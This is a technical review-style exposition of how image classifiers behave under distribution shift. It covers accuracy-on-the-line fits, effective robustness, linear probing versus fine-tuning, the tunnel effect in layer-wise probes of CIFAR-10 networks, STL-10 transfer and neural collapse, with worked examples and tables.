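CIFAR-10.1 comes from the same source as CIFAR-10, so the regular pattern seen on it might not hold for images from a different source. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 trained models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests. They plotted each model's ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and its OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

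They rescaled both axes with the probit function, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and a straight line on ordinary axes must eventually bend or stop. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The probit of an accuracy is Φ⁻¹(acc), the z that gives this probability. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90%, 1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%, so the step from 95% to 99% is longer than the step from 90% to 95%. The finding known as accuracy on the line is that, for many pairs of datasets,

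Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + b,

with the same slope a and intercept b for nearly all models.

On probit axes, a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5 predicts 78% OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy. The probit of 90% is 1.28, subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.78, and Φ(0.78) is about 0.78. At 95% ID accuracy, the same steps give 1.64 − 0.5 = 1.14, or about 87%, and at 99% they give 97%. The predicted loss falls from 12 points to 8 and then to 2, although the shift is the same. On ordinary axes, the slope between 90% and 95% is about 1.8, close to the 1.69 measured on CIFAR-10.1.

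The linear fits for same-class test sets are very tight. R² is the share of the variation in probit-scaled OOD accuracy that the fitted line accounts for.

| Training set | Test set | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet part | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 without monkeys | 0.995 | 456 |
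| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |

The fit is this tight partly because the models vary widely in accuracy. A line through very bad and very good classifiers can have a high R² even if it predicts the ranking of the good ones poorly. Miller and colleagues make a stricter conjecture that, for CIFAR-10.1 and similar shifts, models trained in the usual way on the original training set alone stay within one percentage point of the curve.

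Models moved along the same line when their training changed. Miller and colleagues tested networks after every pass through the CIFAR-10 training set, varied their size and settings, and trained on random subsets as small as 1% of the images. On CIFAR-10.2, R² was 0.99 in each of these experiments. A network that starts from ImageNet weights and then trains on CIFAR-10 also stays on the line, at higher accuracy. Among ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, the one with the best ID accuracy is therefore a good choice for these test sets too.

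The linear relationship between ID accuracy and accuracy on new images did not always hold. For CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, R² was only 0.44. In Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection in tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% on the new images. For wildlife photographs from new camera traps, the correlation was weaker under one way of dividing the data, and pretrained networks followed a different line.

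### Where a line could come from

Miller and colleagues show that a line can arise in a simple model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The images of class y are points scattered around the centre yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ · x, and its accuracy is

acc = Φ(θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖)).

The probit of the accuracy is thus the distance from the class centre to the boundary, measured in standard deviations. Now let the new dataset replace μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and replace σ with γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

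Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc) + β(θ · Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖).

In a space of d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen without knowledge of that direction. The last term therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With thousands of dimensions, the term nearly vanishes, and all the classifiers fall on a line with slope α/γ.

This line always passes through 50% on both axes, so the model does not explain an intercept such as the −0.5 above. It does suggest two conditions for a linear fit. The classifier must not have learned anything about Δ, a condition that pretraining on other data could violate, and the scatter must keep its shape. Gaussian noise changes the shape because it adds equal variation in every direction, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs usually vary together. Miller and colleagues tested this by instead adding noise with the same covariance as CIFAR-10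 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

### Effective robustness

Because ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy so well, a new training method can raise OOD accuracy merely by making the classifier better in general. Effective robustness removes this part. It is the OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts:

ρ = acc_OOD − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + b).

On the example line, a model with 90% ID and 82% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of about 4 points. A model with 95% ID and 87% OOD accuracy has roughly none, although it is more accurate on both datasets.

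Positive effective robustness is not always desirable. Miller and colleagues point out that a model can rise above the line by answering at random some of the time. Suppose a ten-class model on the example line, with 95% ID and 87.4% OOD accuracy, gives a random answer for 6% of images. Its ID accuracy falls to about 90% and its OOD accuracy to about 83%. The line predicts 78% OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, so the model gains more than four points of effective robustness although it is less accurate on both datasets.

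Some papers define effective robustness differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) defines it as the ratio acc_OOD / acc_ID. On the example line, this ratio is 0.87 for a model with 90% ID accuracy and 0.92 for one with 95%, although both have zero effective robustness by the other definition. The two definitions can also rank models in opposite orders. A model with 90% ID and 79% OOD accuracy lies slightly above the line, and one with 95% and 87% lies slightly below it, but the second has the higher ratio. When two models have the same ID accuracy, the definitions always agree on which is more robust.

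Ponnock found such a reversal with real networks. The study compared vision transformers that started from a pretrained network's weights with others that started from random weights and learned to copy its attention maps, which record how much each part of the image draws on every other part. It averaged robustness over four OOD versions of ImageNet. The networks that started from pretrained weights were more robust by the ratio in all three pairs of runs. The copying networks were more robust in two of the three pairs when robustness was measured by distance from a line fitted to all 24 networks in the study. Among the copying networks, the correlation between robustness and the length of training was +0.98 by the ratio and between −0.56 and −0.85 by distance, depending on which networks were used to fit the line. The fitted line is uncertain because the 24 networks cover only a narrow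 range of ID accuracy, but the correlation by distance was negative for every usable choice of networks.

### Fine-tuning, probing and STL-10

Most practitioners start from a pretrained network. Kumar and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scores 98% on CIFAR-10 but 82% on STL-10. They compared fine-tuning with a linear probe trained on the same data, and with a method that fits the probe first and then fine-tunes the whole network from there.

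| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | STL-10 | OOD average, ten shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97.3% | 92.3% | 82.4% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 91.8% | 82.7% | 85.1% | 66.2% |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 97.5% | 93.5% | 90.7% | 68.9% |

The probe is almost ten points worse than fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.1 but nearly three points better on STL-10. Which dataset is harder also depends on the method, since the fine-tuned network does better on CIFAR-10.1 than on STL-10 and the opposite is true of the probe. Part of the reason may be that STL-10's images come from ImageNet, so pretraining had already used photographs from that source, and perhaps some of the test photographs.

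Fine-tuning can damage good features because it changes them only where doing so reduces the error on the training images. A small example, similar to Kumar and colleagues' own, shows this. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced the ideal single feature, h = x₁ + x₂, and the head multiplies h by a number v. x₂ is 0 in all the training data.

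A linear probe keeps h fixed and learns v = 2, which gives the correct output for every input, including those with x₂ ≠ 0. Fine-tuning also adjusts the feature h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where b₁ and b₂ both start at 1. Because x₂ is always 0 in training, b₂ does not affect the training error and never changes. Fine-tuning increases v and b₁ together until their product is 2. If the head starts at v = 0 and the training steps are very small, v² − b₁² stays at −1, so training ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The network now fits the training data perfectly, but for the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 it outputs 1.25 instead of 2, because v was fitted to the larger b₁ and this input depends on b₂, which is still 1.

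Fitting the probe first avoids the problem, because the head then starts at v = 2, where the training error is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. With imperfect features, fine-tuning would still make some changes, but smaller ones.

The theorem behind this argument covers a two-layer linear network that predicts a number and trains with squared error in infinitesimally small steps. It needs several conditions:

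- The correct output must be a linear function of a small set of ideal features, and the pretrained features must be close to them.
- The training inputs must lie in a subspace that leaves out many directions, while the OOD inputs extend into all of them.
- The ideal features must overlap both with the training subspace and with the directions outside it.
- Fine-tuning must start from a random or zero head.

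As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of the linear probe's out-of-distribution error to that of fine-tuning tends to zero. This holds at every point during fine-tuning, so stopping early does not help. On in-distribution data, fine-tuning has the lower error if the pretrained features are imperfect, because it can correct them and the probe cannot.

The experiments mostly agree with these predictions, even though real image classifiers are not linear networks. The probe had higher OOD accuracy on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which are the most similar to their training sets. With features from a weaker pretraining method, fine-tuning was more accurate than the probe, by 71% to 66%, on a shift where the probe had previously been more accurate. Choosing the stopping point with OOD test images raised the fine-tuning average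 only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probes chosen in the same way. Probing and then fine-tuning was best, or tied for best within the margin of error, on all ten shifts.

The direct evidence of distortion is weaker. On photographs of animals, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Fitting the probe first had a much clearer effect, cutting both distances to about 0.001.

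The probe is less accurate than the fine-tuned model on CIFAR-10 but more accurate on STL-10, so the two cannot lie on one rising line relating accuracy on the two datasets. Miller and colleagues found a tight fit to such a line among the models they tested, but a frozen network with good features learned from other data can depart from it.

### Newer networks and newer pairs of datasets

In recent experiments, accuracy still drops on a careful copy of the original test set. The three transformers that Ponnock fine-tuned on 100 ImageNet classes scored about 89% on the original validation images and, calculated from the reported ratios, about 80% on the copy, ImageNet-V2. These are small networks pretrained on only those 100 classes, so the nine-point drop does not describe the best models of 2026.

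Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, tested several other pairs of datasets. They compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a version whose features rearrange in a fixed way when the image turns by 90 degrees. They trained both networks from scratch on each dataset and tested them on another of the same kind. The table gives the rotation-aware version's lead in percentage points.

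| Trained on | Tested on | Lead on original validation images | Lead on new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | Tsinghua Dogs | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | Places365 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| PCam (tissue samples) | Camelyon17 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The network that was better on the original dataset was also better on the new one each time, and on the dogs it kept its whole lead. Accuracy on the line would predict this, although two networks are far too few to establish a line. Hölzl and colleagues give the leads on the new datasets but not the accuracies, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy either network lost. The tissue result needs the most caution, because OOD accuracy varied widely among equally good models in the earlier Camelyon17 experiments. On ImageNet-V2 the standard ConvNeXt led by 4.45 points, which fits Hölzl and colleagues' finding that the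 rotation-aware design helps most when training images are scarce.

Before testing on Tsinghua Dogs, Hölzl and colleagues removed 501 images that were byte-for-byte identical to images in Oxford Pets. A network could have scored well on those photographs by memorising them, which would have overstated how well it handles new ones. But matching bytes misses copies that someone has cropped, resized or saved again. Recht and colleagues used a stricter check for CIFAR-10.1, inspecting by eye the ten nearest matches for every new image. Hölzl and colleagues also tested on ciFAIR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 without duplicates, and the rotation-aware network kept its lead.

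## What do the layers of a CIFAR-10 network keep for STL-10?

A trained classifier's accuracy doesn't show which of its layers hold the information a new dataset needs. Masarczyk and colleagues looked for that information by fitting linear probes throughout networks trained on small images. Their main finding is that the later layers make features worse for new datasets. In a short appendix passage about STL-10, they claim that features transfer well when the new dataset shares classes with the training data.

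### Networks, probes and numerical rank

The experiments used three families of network, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10. The simplest were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. ResNet-34 has 34 layers and skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. Most results are averages over three runs.

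At each layer they fitted a probe for 30 passes through the labelled images, with no penalty on the weights. They also measured how many directions the features vary in. If h_i are the features of image i at one layer and h̄ is their average, the covariance matrix is

C = (1/n) Σ_i (h_i − h̄)(h_i − h̄)ᵀ.

The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the features' covariance matrix are the variances of the features along perpendicular directions. The numerical rank is the number of these values that exceed 0.001 × σ₁. For example, if the variances are 100, 40, 5, 0.2 and 0.05, the threshold is 0.1 and the rank is 4. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, a direction counts if its standard deviation is more than about 3% of the largest.

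If all images of a class had identical features, a ten-class dataset would reduce to ten points. Ten points span at most nine directions around their average, so the rank could not exceed 9. But a low rank doesn't prove that information is gone, because a probe may still be able to use a direction that falls just below the threshold for counting towards the rank.

### Where the tunnel begins

Probe accuracy on the training classes rises steeply through the early layers and then levels off. Masarczyk and colleagues split the network at the first layer where the probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, which is 88.4% for a network that ends at 93%. They call the layers up to that point the extractor, because these layers build features that a linear classifier can separate, and the remaining layers the tunnel. They also tried a threshold of 98%.

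| Network | Training set | Boundary at 95% | Boundary at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | layer 8 | layer 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | layer 20 | layer 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | layer 29 | layer 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | layer 17 | layer 17 |

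The boundary is sharp in VGG-19. But in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold by three percentage points moves it by nine layers, and other parts of the paper place it at layer 19 or 21. Layer 20 is therefore best treated as an approximate boundary, since the change across layers is gradual.

In the tunnel of a CIFAR-10 MLP or VGG-19, the numerical rank falls to roughly the number of classes. The fall is less steady in ResNet-34. In VGG-19, the images of each class also draw together while the class centres move apart. The rank collapses within the first 75 training steps. The tunnel still contributes to the classifier, since accuracy fell significantly when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their initial values.

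Harun and colleagues object that the 95% rule uses only accuracy on the training classes, although the tunnel is supposed to be where transfer gets worse. In one of their 17-layer networks, the rule would start the tunnel at layer 14, where accuracy on the training classes reached 95% of its final value, but OOD accuracy began falling at layer 9.

### Ten classes from CIFAR-100

The main test of transfer used networks trained on CIFAR-10, with probes trained on their layers to classify images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 almost only in its classes. In most of these experiments, the probe was most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, and both accuracy and rank fell after that layer.

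Rank and OOD accuracy also moved together in ResNet-34, where both jumped at layer 29, the end of the network's second-to-last stage, before falling again. Without skip connections, the jump disappeared and OOD accuracy fell more. This makes a link between rank and transfer plausible, but it doesn't show that low rank causes the loss of accuracy, because training could produce both.

Another experiment shows that the tunnel can lower accuracy. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and saved the extractor and tunnel after each stage. They then fitted a new head for the first five classes, which scored 74.4% when attached directly to the second-stage extractor and 56.1% with the first-stage tunnel in between. Harun and colleagues repeated the comparison with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, at 32 pixels, but there the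 tunnel raised accuracy from 45.6% to 51.4%. Their larger study found that some networks have no tunnel.

### Fewer classes, longer tunnel

The number of training classes affects where the tunnel begins. A ResNet-34 trained on three or five CIFAR-10 classes reached the 95% mark at layer 19. With all ten classes it reached it at layer 21, and with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 at layer 31. The change was smaller for VGG-19, from layer 6 with three classes to layer 9 with 100. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10, OOD accuracy also began to drop at a later layer with more training classes.

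Datasets with fewer classes usually have fewer images, but Harun and colleagues varied the two separately and found that the number of classes matters much more. Masarczyk and colleagues had earlier argued that the number of images doesn't explain the pattern, using CINIC-10, which has ten classes like CIFAR-10 but far more images. The tunnel of VGG-19 starts at layer 7 for both datasets. In ResNet-34, however, it starts four layers earlier for CINIC-10 in the same set of runs, so their argument holds for only one of the two networks.

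Extra depth mostly goes into the tunnel. The MLPs built their features in the first four layers or so, however many layers followed.

Training also affects how much accuracy the late layers lose. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary networks with networks whose class scores start out very small. Scores can be made small by dividing them by a large constant, the "temperature", before turning them into probabilities. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, OOD accuracy was 29% lower at the final layer than at the best layer under ordinary training, and 54% lower when the initial scores were small. The decline in one network is therefore a poor guide to the decline in another, even if both learn the same classes.

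### STL-10 declines least

For the appendix experiment, Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and probed every layer on several other datasets. Apart from the three training sets, the paper lists these six:

| Dataset | Classes | Images per class, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | 1,300 labelled |
| SVHN | 10 digits | 60,000 |
| Oxford Pets | 37 breeds of cat and dog | 200 |
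| Food-101 | 101 foods | 1,000 |
| 102-Flower | 102 kinds of flower | 40 to 258 |
| Places-365 | 365 kinds of scene | 5,000 |

On every dataset except CIFAR-10, probe accuracy fell from the beginning of the tunnel onward, apart from the jump at layer 29 of ResNet-34. It fell least on STL-10. Masarczyk and colleagues note that nine of the ten STL-10 classes also occur in CIFAR-10, although the images come from ImageNet. They infer that a network can "generalize well" to a new dataset that has "semantic similarities" with the training data.

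STL-10 accuracy also fell, so even with shared classes the penultimate layer was not the best place for a probe. In the experiment, two networks lost a smaller fraction of their best accuracy on STL-10 than on the other datasets. We would need separate evidence to tell whether they generalised well and whether the shared classes explain the smaller loss.

### Did the networks generalise well?

Masarczyk and colleagues normalised the curves, so they don't show the actual accuracies. Normalising also affects which decline looks largest. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on one dataset and from 30% to 20% on another, both lose ten points, but the first normalised curve ends at 0.88 and the second at 0.67. Guessing also scores higher on STL-10 (10%) than on a dataset with 102 classes (about 1%). Both effects tend to make the decline look smaller on a dataset with few, easy classes.

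The probes were also trained on STL-10 labels, so the flat STL-10 curve shows that a linear classifier could still separate the STL-10 classes using the late features. It does not show that boundaries learned on CIFAR-10 would fit STL-10.

Two other papers give the missing accuracies for unchanged classifiers. *Contrastively Smoothed Class Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 77.0% on the nine classes shared with STL-10, with the STL-10 images shrunk to 32 pixels. In *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025), a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 scored 71.1% on STL-10. CIFAR-10 has no monkey class, so if monkeys made up a tenth of the test images, the network got that tenth wrong and scored 79% on the shared classes.

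According to *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* (2017), a network trained on CIFAR-10 did better on STL-10 than one trained on STL-10's own labelled images, most likely because there are so few of them. So there is good evidence that CIFAR-10 networks are useful on STL-10, mostly from outside the tunnel paper.

### Were the shared classes the reason?

STL-10 differs from the other five datasets in several ways. Its classes match CIFAR-10's and are few and broad, and its pictures mostly show a single animal or vehicle. Places-365 shows whole scenes, SVHN shows printed digits, and the flower and pet datasets require much finer distinctions.

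Small images make the finer tasks even harder. Masarczyk and colleagues shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves a flower image of 256 by 256 pixels with one sixty-fourth of its original pixels. At that size, a cat is still recognisable but the shape of a stamen is lost. The remaining cues for telling flowers apart may be mostly colour and coarse texture, and a network is unlikely to keep those in its late layers if they don't help it classify CIFAR-10 images.

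The datasets also differ in their number of labelled images, which affects how thoroughly each probe was fitted. With the paper's batch size of 512, 30 passes through STL-10's 5,000 training images take about 300 weight updates, while 30 passes through all of Places-365 would take more than 100,000. More updates make it easier to use features that vary little, so this difference should have hurt STL-10 compared with Places-365 and can't explain why STL-10 came out ahead.

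Oxford Pets is the most informative of the comparisons. Every picture in it shows a cat or a dog, and CIFAR-10 has a class for each, yet Pets declined more than STL-10. This suggests that familiar kinds of object aren't enough to protect the features. Pets is labelled by breed, and CIFAR-10 training never required the network to tell breeds apart. "Semantic similarities" is therefore too loose a description of what the two datasets need to share. The new labels probably have to draw the same distinctions as the training labels, which would fit the idea that the tunnel keeps mainly the differences between training classes. However, Pets also has fewer images per class than STL-10, so this comparison is confounded too.

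Results from Harun and colleagues suggest that networks may retain accuracy on STL-10 relatively easily, even without shared training classes. They trained 28 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, varying the design, image size and augmentation, and probed them on eight other datasets, which they say shared no classes with the training set. STL-10 kept the largest share of its best accuracy in 19 of the 28 networks, tied for the largest in two more, and never ranked below third. In a ResNet-34 trained on 32-pixel images without augmentation, the penultimate layer kept 73% of the best accuracy on STL-10, compared with 20 to 22% on birds, aircraft and flowers.

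STL-10's good performance in the ImageNet network somewhat weakens the evidence that shared classes caused its flat curve in the CIFAR-10 networks. The evidence would be weaker still if STL-10 and ImageNet were unrelated, but STL-10's images come from ImageNet, and a network that has learned several of ImageNet's dog breeds has learned a good deal about STL-10's broader class "dog".

### Two missing controls

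The monkey class in STL-10 can serve as a control because it is the only one of the ten classes that CIFAR-10 lacks. Its images match those of the other nine classes in source, size and number labelled, and its label is equally broad. One could fit a single probe to all ten classes at each layer and plot the accuracy for each class. If training on a class protects its features, accuracy on monkeys should fall in the tunnel while accuracy on the other classes stays nearly flat. The paper does not report these per-class accuracies.

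A drop in accuracy on monkeys would barely change overall accuracy. Suppose the probe is right on 80% of the shared classes at every layer, while its accuracy on monkeys falls from 70% to 40%. Its overall accuracy then falls only from 79% to 76%, and the normalised curve ends at 0.96. The small decline that Masarczyk and colleagues saw could in principle come largely from lower accuracy on monkeys.

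One class is weak evidence, since monkeys might be unusually hard or easy to tell from dogs and cats. With 800 test images and an accuracy near 60%, sampling error alone is about ±3 percentage points. A stronger test would retrain the CIFAR-10 network without cats and compare its curve for STL-10's cats with the curve from the full network. Both curves would use the same test images and labels, so only the training classes would differ. Repeating this for each of the nine shared classes would show whether the effect is general.

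The other control holds the classes fixed and changes the source. CINIC-10 is well suited to this, because Darlow and colleagues built the source of every image into its filename. A tester can therefore take only the ImageNet images, which have CIFAR-10's ten classes and are already 32 pixels wide. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CINIC-10 but did not report probing a CIFAR-10 network on its ImageNet part. Together with two sets of unshared classes, it would make a complete comparison:

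| Source of images | Classes shared with CIFAR-10 | Classes not shared |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Images | CIFAR-10 test images | ten CIFAR-100 classes |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 32 pixels | CINIC-10, ImageNet part | ten other broad ImageNet groups |

If sharing classes with the training set preserves the features, then for both sources the probes in the right-hand column should lose more accuracy in the tunnel than those in the left. If STL-10 did well because shrunken ImageNet photographs are easy to classify, both curves in the bottom row should be nearly flat. Every probe should use the same number of labelled images, none of them from the CIFAR-10 training set, which the network has already fitted.

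The levels of the curves would still be hard to compare, because the labels in CINIC-10 are noisier. Even a VGG-16 trained on CINIC-10 gets 12.2% of its test images wrong. The decline from the best layer to the last would be more informative, if the tester reports it both in percentage points and in normalised form.

The filenames also record each image's original ImageNet category, so researchers could use the same images to test whether the fineness of the labels matters. They could train one probe to classify the dogs, cats and birds by CIFAR-10 class and another by narrower ImageNet category. If only the second probe's accuracy fell in the tunnel, the cause could not be the images' source or the kinds of object they show, because both probes would use the same images.

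## Why do shared classes make transfer easier?

CIFAR-10 networks kept more of their probe accuracy on STL-10 than on datasets with other classes, but that comparison does not show why. Three explanations are plausible, and all three could be true.

*Selective compression* means that training preserves the differences between the training classes and shrinks others. Late features would then separate cats from trucks in new photographs, but not one breed of cat from another. A *common labelling rule* means that the same picture would get the same label in both datasets, so a single classifier can be right on both. *Common origin* means that people found both sets of images by searching the web for nouns, so the objects may have similar positions and backgrounds.

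The three explanations predict different results when only the labels or only the photographs change:

| Change | Selective compression | Common labelling rule | Common origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer labels, same photographs | late features separate the new labels poorly | the old classifier has no outputs for the new labels | no reason for a loss |
| Same labels, different kind of photograph | late features may still separate the classes | one classifier can be right on both, but training may not find it | accuracy falls as positions and backgrounds change |

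### Selective compression

The extreme form of selective compression is neural collapse, which occurs late in training. Masarczyk and colleagues list four parts to it. The features of each class contract to a single point, their average, and the class averages become equally distant from one another. The head's weights for each class line up with that class's average, and the network assigns each input to the class whose average is nearest.

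Take C classes, subtract the overall mean from the class averages and scale them to length 1. After neural collapse, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), or −1/9 for ten classes. Their inner products form the matrix

G = (C/(C − 1)) I − (1/(C − 1)) 11ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying G by a column of ones gives zero, and multiplying it by any column whose entries sum to zero only rescales that column by C/(C − 1). The class averages therefore use all C − 1 directions available to C points, and spread equally over them. A fully collapsed CIFAR-10 network has no direction left for breed, pose or background.

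An example with a single feature shows how this could affect a new task. Suppose the feature averages a for one class and −a for the other, with normally distributed scatter of standard deviation σ around both averages. With the boundary at zero, accuracy is Φ(a/σ), where Φ is the normal probability function used earlier for the probit scale. This gives 84% when a = σ and 54% when a = 0.1σ. So if a late layer keeps a = σ for cats and dogs but cuts it to 0.1σ for two breeds, a probe can still tell cats from dogs but does barely better than guessing on the breeds.

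This assumes that the scatter stays the same while the difference shrinks. If a layer multiplies the whole feature by 0.1, a and σ shrink together and accuracy stays at 84%. More generally, if a layer turns the features h into Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, a probe with weights w on the old features has an exact equivalent with weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w on the new ones. An unpenalised probe can therefore undo any invertible linear shrinkage. For accuracy to fall, something else has to happen:

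- *Discarded dimensions.* A layer may have fewer outputs than inputs, or set negative values to zero, as most image networks do.
- *Later noise.* Other properties of the image may add scatter after the shrinkage. If a = σ, the layer multiplies the feature by 0.1 and later layers add scatter of size σ, accuracy is Φ(0.1/√1.01), or 54%.
- *Limited samples.* With fewer labelled images than features, many probes fit the images perfectly, and the usual fitting methods favour those with small weights, which rely on large features.
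- *Regularisation.* A penalty on large weights makes small features expensive to use.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, tested whether collapse extends to new images. They divided the variance of features within classes by the variance between class averages. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this ratio approached zero on the training images, but on test images it stayed well above zero for every network and dataset pair they tried. The late features of a new image therefore still carry some information beyond its class.

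Complete collapse on new images would make the features nearly useless for finer labels. Hui and colleagues imagine a network that sorts ten classes into animals and objects, five in each group. If the network maps every new image to one of two points, a classifier using those points must give every image at the same point the same label. It can be right about only one class in five, so its accuracy cannot exceed 20%.

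In an experiment close to this example, Hui and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 to separate four CIFAR-10 vehicle classes from four animal classes and saved its weights at several stages. They then fine-tuned each saved version on other CIFAR-10 images with all eight labels. The more the original training features had collapsed, the lower the accuracy after fine-tuning. All the images came from CIFAR-10, so a difference in origin can't explain the result. However, the saved versions also differed in how long they had trained, which could have had other effects. Fine-tuning also changes the features it starts from. They did not report linear probes because those did much worse than fine-tuning, as one would expect if the frozen features had lost much of the difference between, say, cats and horses.

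Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, take a more favourable view of collapse. For two classes with feature averages μ₁ and μ₂ and variances Var₁ and Var₂, they measure it by

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

with smaller values meaning more collapse. In the one-feature example V is σ²/(4a²), which is 0.25 when a = σ and 25 when a = 0.1σ. They prove that if V is small on a large enough training set, it is probably also small on new images of the same classes. They argue that this extends to new classes when the network has learned many classes and the new ones come at random from the same pool. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) describes a bound with a similar message: given enough training classes and enough images of each, collapse leads to small errors on new classes even with few labelled images of them.

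The two views conflict less than they seem. A network that separates hundreds of classes must keep many differences between them, and some of these will also separate new classes from the same pool. A network that separates two groups, or even ten classes, needs far fewer. The definitions of collapse also differ. Hui and colleagues count only complete contraction on test images, while Galanti and colleagues show that a ratio stays small.

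### Making a network compress more

If compression harms transfer to new classes, a network that compresses more should transfer worse. Masarczyk and colleagues changed the amount of compression by raising the softmax temperature T, the constant that divides the class scores.

At a high temperature, all C classes start with almost equal probability, so every image has a loss of about log C. The network can only reduce this loss by making its scores much larger, which it does mainly by strengthening a few directions that each layer passes to the next. If ten layers each double one direction and leave the others alone, that direction ends up 1,024 times as large. The others become negligible, so the numerical rank of the features falls. This also limits later learning, because the gradient for a layer's weights cannot have a higher rank than the features entering that layer.

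The table gives their results for a series of temperatures. OOD loss is the drop in probe accuracy from the best layer to the last, as a percentage of the best layer's accuracy. The OOD dataset is SVHN, which contains images of house numbers.

| Network and training set | T | OOD loss | Rank of class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 8% | 9 |
| | 10 | 42% | 9 |
| | 1,000 | 52% | 9 |
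| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 12% | 99 |
| | 10 | 37% | 99 |
| | 200 | 50% | 61 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 69% | 74 |
| | 10 | 62% | 55 |
| | 100 | 69% | 45 |

Higher temperatures increased the loss sharply in both ResNets. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the paper also gives the 29% loss mentioned earlier for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but the direction is the same. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a high temperature reduced the rank from 947 to 128 and raised the loss on CIFAR-100 from 5% to 22%.

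However, the rank of the class scores is a poor guide to the loss. In ResNet-34, most of the increase in loss came between T = 1 and T = 10, while the rank stayed at 99. In VGG-19, the rank fell from 74 to 45 and the loss hardly changed. The scores for ten classes can have a rank of at most ten, so their rank is little guide to what earlier layers have compressed. Masarczyk and colleagues also prove that scores of rank two can be enough for any number of classes. For example, ten class averages can lie evenly around a circle, with each average also serving as the weights for its class. An image at one of the averages then gets its highest score for the correct class.

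VGG-19 was already heavily compressed at the ordinary temperature. Masarczyk and colleagues attribute this to its initial scores, which are orders of magnitude smaller than a ResNet's. When they lowered the temperature to compensate, the collapse moved to deeper layers. The sharp tunnel in VGG-19 therefore depends partly on the size of its initial scores, as well as on the classes it learns. They distinguish this compression from neural collapse because it begins early in training and none of their networks met all four conditions for neural collapse.

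These experiments support a link between compression and poor transfer, but they don't show that the compression is selective. SVHN differs from CIFAR in both its classes and its images, and the study included no test set with the same classes. Probing the same networks on STL-10 would help test for selectivity. If accuracy on STL-10 held steady as the temperature rose, while accuracy on SVHN fell, that would strongly support selective compression. If both fell equally, the high temperature would simply be making the features worse. The probes also had a small penalty on their weights, unlike those in the tunnel experiments, so they may have missed information in small features.

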